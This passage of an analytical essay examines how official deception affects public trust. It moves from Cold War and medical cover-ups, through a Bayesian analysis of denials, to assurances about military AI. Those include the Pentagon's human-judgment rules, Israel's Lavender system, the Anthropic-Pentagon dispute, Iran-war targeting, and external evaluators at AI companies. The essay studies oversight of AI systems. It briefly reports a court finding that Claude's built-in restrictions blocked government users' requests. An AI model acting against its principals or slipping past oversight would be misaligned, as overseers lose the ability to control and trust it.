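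In both medical cases, a government misused people's bodies or their children's health care, which is more personal than a false story about an aircraft. The most similar technology cases are the fallout in Nevada and New Mexico and the anthrax in Sverdlovsk, where officials also concealed a danger to health. In Pakistan, and probably at Tuskegee, the reaction was strongest in particular communities, so a national poll would have missed most of it. To find out whether the AEC's assurances did lasting harm to trust, researchers would need to compare towns like St. George with similar towns outside the fallout's path.

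### Experiments with cover-ups and conspiracy claims

Survey experiments give up realism for control. Researchers choose at random who reads a story and then ask everyone the same questions.

In *Do I Think BLS Data are BS?* (2015), the political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein and David Glick tested how a claim of official deception affects trust in government. Shortly before the 2012 election, some of President Obama's opponents had claimed that officials were manipulating the US unemployment rate, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes, to help him. Einstein and Glick showed a version of this claim to some participants. Those who read it reported less trust in government, including in institutions that had nothing to do with the statistics.

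The effect weakened when the researchers first asked participants whether they believed the claim, apparently because stopping to consider it made people more sceptical. That is mildly encouraging, but in ordinary life people often see such claims without anyone asking whether they believe them.

The claim about the unemployment rate had no good evidence behind it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people react to true accounts of deception. Einstein and Glick came closer in a 2013 conference paper on a real scandal that had just broken, the tax agency's extra scrutiny of conservative groups. People who read about the scandal became more willing to believe unrelated conspiracy claims about the government.

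Such experiments usually measure opinions within minutes, and the effect may fade within days. But they show that distrust can spread from one agency to another that has done nothing wrong. Distrust spread in a similar way among the Pakistani parents who avoided ordinary doctors, with much more serious results.

### Olmsted on secrecy and conspiracy theories

The historian Kathryn Olmsted argues in *Real Enemies* (2009) that government secrecy has helped to produce false conspiracy theories. Before the First World War, she writes, Americans mostly feared that outsiders such as Catholics or bankers were plotting to take over the government. As the federal government acquired secret police powers, spies and classified weapons, more people came to suspect the government itself of conspiring. They had some reason to, because officials did sometimes conspire, and their denials of real plots made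 it hard to tell which other denials were true.

The murder of President John F. Kennedy in 1963 is one of her main examples. The CIA did not tell the Warren Commission, which investigated the murder, that it had been trying to kill the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. A Senate inquiry revealed those plots in 1975. The CIA's silence left the official investigation incomplete on an obvious question, though it doesn't show that the agency was involved in Kennedy's death. In polls, the share of Americans who thought that more than one person was involved rose from 52 per cent just after the murder to 81 per cent in 1976. Watergate and the first national broadcast of a film of the shooting both came between those polls, so the increase had several possible causes.

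Her account fits several of the technology cases. Leon Davidson formed his mistaken theory about flying saucers while the CIA was lying to him about a tape. Robert Salas says the Air Force ordered him never to discuss the missile failure, and he still suspects a cover-up.

In *American Conspiracy Theories* (2014), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent studied a sample of more than 100,000 readers' letters published in newspapers between 1890 and 2010. They found peaks in conspiracy theories in the 1890s and around 1950, but no general rise. This is a serious objection to the idea that government secrecy drives conspiracy theories, because they should then have become much more common after 1945, when the secret state grew fastest. Uscinski and Parent also found that people tend to accuse whichever group holds power, so Republicans suspect a Democratic president and Democrats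 suspect a Republican one.

Olmsted's claim is partly about whom people accuse, so a steady number of letters does not refute it. But the letters suggest that secrecy is more likely to shape what conspiracy theories are about than to make people prone to believing them. Paul Bennewitz, for example, already believed in aliens when the deception began.

### Whether late disclosure repairs trust

The Air Force published its Mogul explanation of Roswell 47 years after the event, and two years later 71 per cent of Americans still thought that the government was withholding information about UFOs. Nobody had asked the same question before the report came out, so it may have persuaded some people, but it did not persuade most.

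The 2026 releases have not obviously reassured people either. A month after they began, CBS News asked whether the files made people more or less likely to believe that alien life had visited Earth. Most (57 per cent) said the files made no difference, 29 per cent said more likely and 14 per cent said less. But 43 per cent had heard little or nothing about the files and 59 per cent had watched none of the videos, which means many respondents were not reacting to the evidence.

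The blacked-out passages may have made matters worse. In *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested how people responded to documents about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but some people believe that a missile hit the aircraft. Participants who read complete documents became less inclined to believe in a conspiracy, but most or all of that effect disappeared when the researchers blacked out parts of the same documents. An agency that releases a heavily censored file may therefore get little credit for it, even when it has good reasons to censor.

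Pakistan provides the most hopeful evidence. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that the gap in vaccination began to narrow among children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators started working with local religious leaders and carrying books and videos in which Muslim scholars endorsed the vaccines. The economists think these efforts may explain the recovery, though they did not test this directly. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again, but that came too late to have started the recovery.

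Trust does not always return so quickly. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research by Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero on French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa, which found harmful effects generations later. Those campaigns lasted decades and forced people to accept dangerous injections, so they may have affected people more deeply than a single spying operation.

An agency that admits to a lie is asking people to believe the source that deceived them, whereas parents in Pakistan heard about the vaccines from people they already trusted. This is only one case, but it suggests that the choice of messenger can matter more than the official admission.

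### What a denial is worth

Suppose that residents near a laboratory suspect it of hiding a danger and its managers deny it. How much should the denial reassure them? It depends on how often the managers would deny a danger that was real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

odds after the denial = odds before × P(denial if danger) ÷ P(denial if none).

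*P* stands for probability, and the odds are the chance of danger divided by the chance of no danger. If the residents initially put the chance of danger at 20 per cent, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. We assume that the managers always deny danger when there is none.

Of a hundred such laboratories, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe. If managers deny 90 per cent of real dangers, residents will hear 18 false denials and 80 true ones. A resident who hears a denial should then put the chance of danger at 18 in 98, or about 18 per cent, so the denial provides almost no information. If managers deny only 10 per cent of real dangers, residents will hear two false denials and 80 true ones, and the chance falls to 2 in 82, or 2.4 per cent.

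The table repeats the calculation for people who were more suspicious to begin with.

| Share of real dangers that officials deny | Estimate after a denial, starting from 20% | Estimate after a denial, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 13% |

If officials refused to comment every time, as the Navy did about nuclear weapons on its ships, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. Officials known to deny nearly everything therefore gain only two percentage points over officials who say nothing. They gain much more if the public wrongly believes they are honest. That is why lying can be tempting, and why people who discover the lie have good reason to discount the next denial.

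Most of the harm comes from people doubting denials that are true. Someone might think officials would deny one danger in ten, then learn of a cover-up and decide they would deny half. The next time officials truthfully say that something is safe, that person will see an 11 per cent chance of danger instead of 2.4 per cent. In Pakistan, children went without safe vaccines partly because some parents no longer believed people who said they were safe.

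Both medical studies model the role of people's beliefs. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann include a Bayesian model of how parents revise their beliefs. In an appendix to the 2017 version of their paper, Alsan and Wanamaker model how a man's existing beliefs, his experience of doctors and his closeness to the victims together affect whether he seeks care. Differences in these factors help to explain why the same disclosure can change one community's behaviour and hardly affect another's.

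The formula can't be used to calculate how far one exposed lie should move anyone's estimate, because nobody knows what share of real dangers governments deny. People who judge from famous cases will probably set that share too high, because true denials are soon forgotten, and people who have never heard of those cases may set it too low. How much a lie should count also depends on the kind of secret. The CIA's false story about Azorian is good evidence that it would lie about a submarine, but weak evidence that a health department would lie about drinking water.

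A denial can even justify more suspicion. The calculation assumed that officials always deny false rumours, but a busy agency ignores many of them. If it denies only half of the false rumours and 90 per cent of the true ones, a denial raises the estimated chance that a rumour is true from 20 to 31 per cent.

Repeating a denial adds little evidence if every official is working from the same statement. On the morning after the El Paso closure, the Pentagon's account matched Duffy's, but that was hardly independent confirmation. The Fort Bliss spokesman's surprise was more informative because it did not come from a shared statement.

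An independent check can be far more reassuring than a denial from officials who would have denied the danger anyway. Suppose an inspector would find 80 per cent of real dangers, never raises a false alarm and is free to publish. If the inspector finds nothing, the estimated chance of danger falls from the 18 per cent that remained after the habitual denier's statement to about 4 per cent.

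## Official assurances about military and state AI, and how they could be checked

Few independent inspectors can check what governments promise about artificial intelligence. Armed forces use AI to search surveillance video, rank targets and steer drones, and intelligence services use it to sift personal data. Officials assure the public that these systems are safe, lawful, limited in use or under human control. Nobody has shown that any of the assurances discussed here was a cover story, but vague wording and secret evidence make most of them hard to test.

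### What "human judgment" means in the Pentagon's rules

The main American promise about AI weapons is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people would read it that way. A commander can satisfy the rule by assessing the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so American policy allows fully autonomous weapons.

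The directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate. American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while officers planning a raid may have days. But the flexibility also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate, and outsiders have no standard by which to contradict them.

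The procedural rules are firmer, requiring three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming equipment. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system.

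The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons have gone through the review. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular system. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also knew of no direct official denial.

The rules are changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. No new version appeared to be public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon is late or has kept the revision secret. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon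 memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for the new command to begin operating.

### British and Israeli promises, and domestic surveillance

British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. British ministers have gone further than the Pentagon, saying that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This assurance is more useful because a single leaked document could disprove it. However, a House of Lords committee complained in 2023 that the government had no working definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

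| Government and subject | Assurance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, weapons | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | What level is appropriate, and whether a person approves each target |
| Britain, weapons | Appropriate human oversight, and no fully autonomous weapons | What counts as oversight and as full autonomy |
| Israel, targeting | Analysts examine each target independently | How long they take and how much they rely on software |
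| United States, surveillance | National security agencies will not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | What the government thinks the law allows |

The surveillance promise comes from Trump's June memorandum, which also says that the use of AI must respect civil liberties and privacy law. The promise covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so officials could have made the same promise, and believed it, while the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk.

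The memorandum also orders a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public cannot read all the rules. It cancels President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum and the related guidance, which listed specific uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text pays "lip service" to civil liberties. That may be too harsh, since agency heads remain accountable for following the law, but a list of forbidden uses would be easier to check than a promise to obey the law.

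### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google agreed to supply software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings. The public learned of Google's involvement in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported that employees were arguing about it. Google replied that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

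The first part of that answer appears to have been accurate. The second was harder for Google to guarantee, because an analyst who finds a truck in a video may be gathering general information or helping to select the truck as a target. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and around a dozen resigned. An executive had told worried staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year. The emails also showed that a senior Google scientist had urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI when announcing the contract. They are good evidence that Google wanted to avoid bad publicity, but they do not prove that its description of the software was false.

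Google's engineers helped to expose a military project within about six months of the company joining it. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract for the project, and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. The project continued with other suppliers. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google and three other companies.

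### Israel's reply about Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said the system learned from data about known militants and scored other residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled them. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names reportedly found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

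The Israeli army answered that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one designed to predict who they are. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to verify each target independently under international law.

A lecture from the previous year makes this denial hard to accept as written. In it, an officer who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping service, told a conference at Tel Aviv University how his team had used machine learning in 2021 to find other Hamas members from a list of known ones. He also said that people made the final decisions. *The Guardian* reported the lecture a week after the army's reply. The lecture is strong evidence that the army had used a tool of the kind the reply seemed to rule out, although the officer did not name Lavender and was describing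 an earlier conflict.

The army's spokesmen may have meant that software only suggests names and that analysts do the identifying, much as James Clapper used "collected" in a special sense. Nobody has published a document showing what the spokesmen knew when they wrote the reply, so it remains a disputed denial. The 20-second claim also rests on anonymous testimony. The army could check that claim against its own records if the system logged when each analyst opened and approved a name.

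### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text). The Pentagon used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion.

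In January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Anthropic's Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might try to restrict them. That month the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

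Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had already said publicly that the department had no interest in either disputed use: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly that today's AI models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also said surveillance law had fallen behind, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone.

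Parnell and Amodei could both have been sincere, because Parnell was talking about illegal surveillance and Amodei was worried about surveillance that is legal. Even if the Pentagon never planned to do either thing, it had a principled reason to refuse the terms. Elected officials and their commanders are supposed to decide how the military fights, and a supplier that can object in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers. But a supplier can enforce a promise in a contract, which it can't do with a spokesman's statement.

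Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results on separate legal powers:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her description of the measures. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for protected speech, according to Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out.
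- In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. It found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed over its use in a military operation then under way.

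On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

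Neither ruling depended on whether the Pentagon's assurances about surveillance and autonomous weapons were true. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the military was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The case put contract terms, dates and internal reasons on the public record, which rarely happens with military technology. They became public because a supplier had the money and motive to sue. Anthropic's statements need checking too, because it is an interested party with a reputation for safety to protect.

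The June memorandum may make a repeat less likely. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which the military depends, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as covering suppliers that want to limit government use. There is a good case for stopping a company from switching off a system during a battle, but a supplier that fears losing all its government work may hesitate to ask questions.

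### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. By then Maven had grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the version in use included Claude. Such use would not have contradicted the Pentagon's announcement, which allowed up to six months to replace Anthropic's products.

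Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said in a video that AI tools helped his staff sift data in seconds. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the systems. Outsiders have no evidence that he was wrong, but they cannot tell how carefully people made those decisions.

The pace of the bombing gives only a rough clue to how long officers had to review each target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. That is one every 86 seconds. If 100 officers each worked a 12-hour shift reviewing targets, they would have had 72 minutes per target, while ten officers would have had about seven. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war. Vision of Humanity's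 *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites an official total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 320 a day.

On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing American investigation had found the United States responsible. Whether AI played any part is unknown. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said in March that nobody had confirmed it or ruled it out. Investigators could identify the weapon from the rubble, but they would need the military's records to learn who or what put the building on a target list, and what the person who approved the strike saw.

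Cooper's assurance that a human makes the final decision does not settle much, because the error rate also depends on how many mistakes that human catches. Suppose that software suggests 100 targets, ten of them mistakes, and that officers approve all the correct ones. If the officers catch eight of the mistakes, two of the 92 targets they approve will be wrong, or about 2 per cent. If they catch only one, nine of 99 will be wrong, or about 9 per cent.

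### What the public registers leave out

Governments have begun to publish lists of the AI systems they use, but these lists omit most of the systems discussed here. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. The Act requires police and border agencies to register many of their high-risk systems in a database, but only regulators can read those entries.

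American federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their individual systems. Britain requires government departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in significant decisions, with an exemption for national security. A register also depends on officials filling it in. *The Guardian* found in November 2024 that no British department had added an entry since the requirement began, although the government published a batch of records soon afterwards.

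Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy that knew exactly how a targeting system recognised a missile launcher could disguise its launchers. But a register could record that the army uses software to rank targets, which official videos about Maven already show, without revealing how the software works.

The Pentagon's independent testing office has also lost much of its staff. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, and under Directive 3000.09 it sets standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying that it duplicated other work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Liang (2026) reports in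 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Removing duplication could be sensible, since the services run their own tests. However, the Pentagon made these cuts while buying AI more quickly, and independent tests matter most for software that behaves differently outside the laboratory.

### Evidence that software leaves behind

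Many older secrets left traces that people could see or measure, such as the U-2's glow after sunset or the fallout in film packaging. Software leaves no comparable trace, so a drone that chooses its own target can look exactly like one that an operator is steering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. When its maker described it in 2023, operators still had to approve each attack. The military could remove that requirement with a new instruction, and nobody watching the drone would notice.

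Evidence about military AI can also come from the engineers who build it and from tests of commercial models. Private companies build most AI, and their engineers can change jobs, talk to colleagues and object. Many military systems rely on commercial models that outsiders can test. Any researcher can measure how often a public version of Claude makes mistakes, for example, whereas nobody outside the F-117 programme could measure the aircraft's radar reflection. The military version of Claude may behave differently, however.

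A supplier's business records can also help to check official assurances. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, while admitting that it could not see what customers did on their own machines. Microsoft then examined its own records, including how much storage the customer was using, and found support for parts of the report without reading the customer's data. In September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

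Microsoft could do so because the calls were on its own servers. When a military runs a model on a classified network, the supplier may see very little, which is why Anthropic had to ask about the Maduro operation. In such cases the best evidence is in the military's own logs. These could record what the software suggested, what operators saw, how long they looked and how often they disagreed. A complete log would not depend on anyone's honesty years later, unlike the memories of Richard Doty or the Lavender officers, but officials would have to keep it and let somebody else read it.

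### Testers, inspectors and legislators

Independent testers with security clearances could check an assurance about human judgment. During an exercise, they could mix known mistakes into a list of suggested targets and count how many the officers caught. They could then publish the catch rate and keep the details classified. The result would be weak evidence of how officers behave when they are tired and under fire, so the testers would also need logs from real operations.

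Inspectors general can investigate after something has gone wrong. The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to the department's records, but the defense secretary can block an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence. Congress must then be notified. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

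Congress already has some access. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and until 2029 it must also send them a yearly report on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Legislative text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, sets the same 30-day limit for reporting any waiver of the directive. These rules would make it harder to hide a weapon from Congress altogether. They help the public less, because members who learn something alarming from a secret report may only be able to hint at it, as Ron Wyden did about the phone records.

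In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with stronger requirements. Military AI systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also add to the duties of the testing office, which is shrinking. Liang reports that the House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. Congress had not finished the bill by the start of December.

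Incident reports work best when people can admit a mistake without ruining their careers, but even then officers may not report an error that nobody else has noticed. The public would benefit only if the Pentagon released part of the record, perhaps as yearly totals or as full reports after a delay. Delayed publication protects current operations, but a promise to publish can be short-lived. In 2016 President Barack Obama ordered officials to publish yearly figures on civilians killed in strikes outside war zones. President Donald Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019, though a similar reporting duty that Congress had written into law remained in force.

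Whistleblowers may be the only source when logs are missing or officials will not release them. American law protects intelligence staff who take a concern to an inspector general or the intelligence committees, but not those who give secrets to a newspaper. In 2013 contractors such as Edward Snowden had little protection even if they used official channels, though Congress improved that protection in 2018. An engineer at an AI company may still not know how a classified customer uses the product, and so may have nothing to report.

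Officials who cannot describe a system can still avoid making false statements about it. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon declined to discuss its review of any particular weapon. Like a Glomar response, this refusal does not reassure the public, but it also does not make officials' later statements less credible.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have tried a form of inspection that governments could copy. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

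| Inspectors | Who chooses them | What they can examine | Who can hold back their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company | Much of what employees can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | The company | Subjects within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| The Pentagon's testing office | The president, with the Senate's consent | Tests of major weapons and others that it oversees | Officials can classify reports, but Congress still receives them |
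| The Pentagon's inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | Most of the department's records | The defense secretary can block some inquiries but must justify this to Congress |

METR soon showed that such an evaluator can contradict its host. In November it reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore could not fully check METR's conclusion and had to trust its judgment.

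The comparison with banks only partly holds, because bank examinations are mandatory and these companies volunteered. The evaluators also study the models and the companies that build them, but do not see what a military does with a model on a classified network. An equivalent for military AI would need security clearances, access to operational logs and a right to publish that the defense secretary could not revoke. Congress could create such a body by giving the testing office those powers and restoring its staff.

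### Public opinion and the Cold War comparison

Most polls on government and AI are about regulation, so they give only indirect evidence of public trust in military promises. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In another, published that October, 44 per cent trusted the United States to regulate it well and 47 per cent did not. Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were more trusting (54 per cent) than Democrats (36 per cent). Both surveys came before the Anthropic dispute and the Iran war.

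Fallout booklets and spy planes may be a poor guide to official assurances about AI, because officials now face more scrutiny. When the Atomic Energy Commission told people in Utah that they were safe, the United States had no Freedom of Information Act, permanent intelligence committee in Congress, surveillance court or independent weapons tester. Today the Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, a company can challenge the defense secretary in court, and engineers can organise a protest by email. CSIS notes that the government and its contractors now share more about Maven than ever. Clapper's answer and the cartel drone story at El Paso were also quickly discredited.

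These differences make a secret on the scale of Nevada's fallout harder to keep. But most of these institutions existed in 2013, and they did not prevent Clapper's false answer about the phone records. Some of the checks have since weakened. In addition to the cuts to the testing office, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, leaving it with too few members to issue reports like the one it published on the phone records.

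The Cold War cases are therefore a better guide to how officials behave when nobody can check them than to how often officials go unchecked today. They probably go unchecked less often in the design and purchase of AI, where companies, courts and Congress are all involved, than in its use during operations, where the military holds almost all the evidence.
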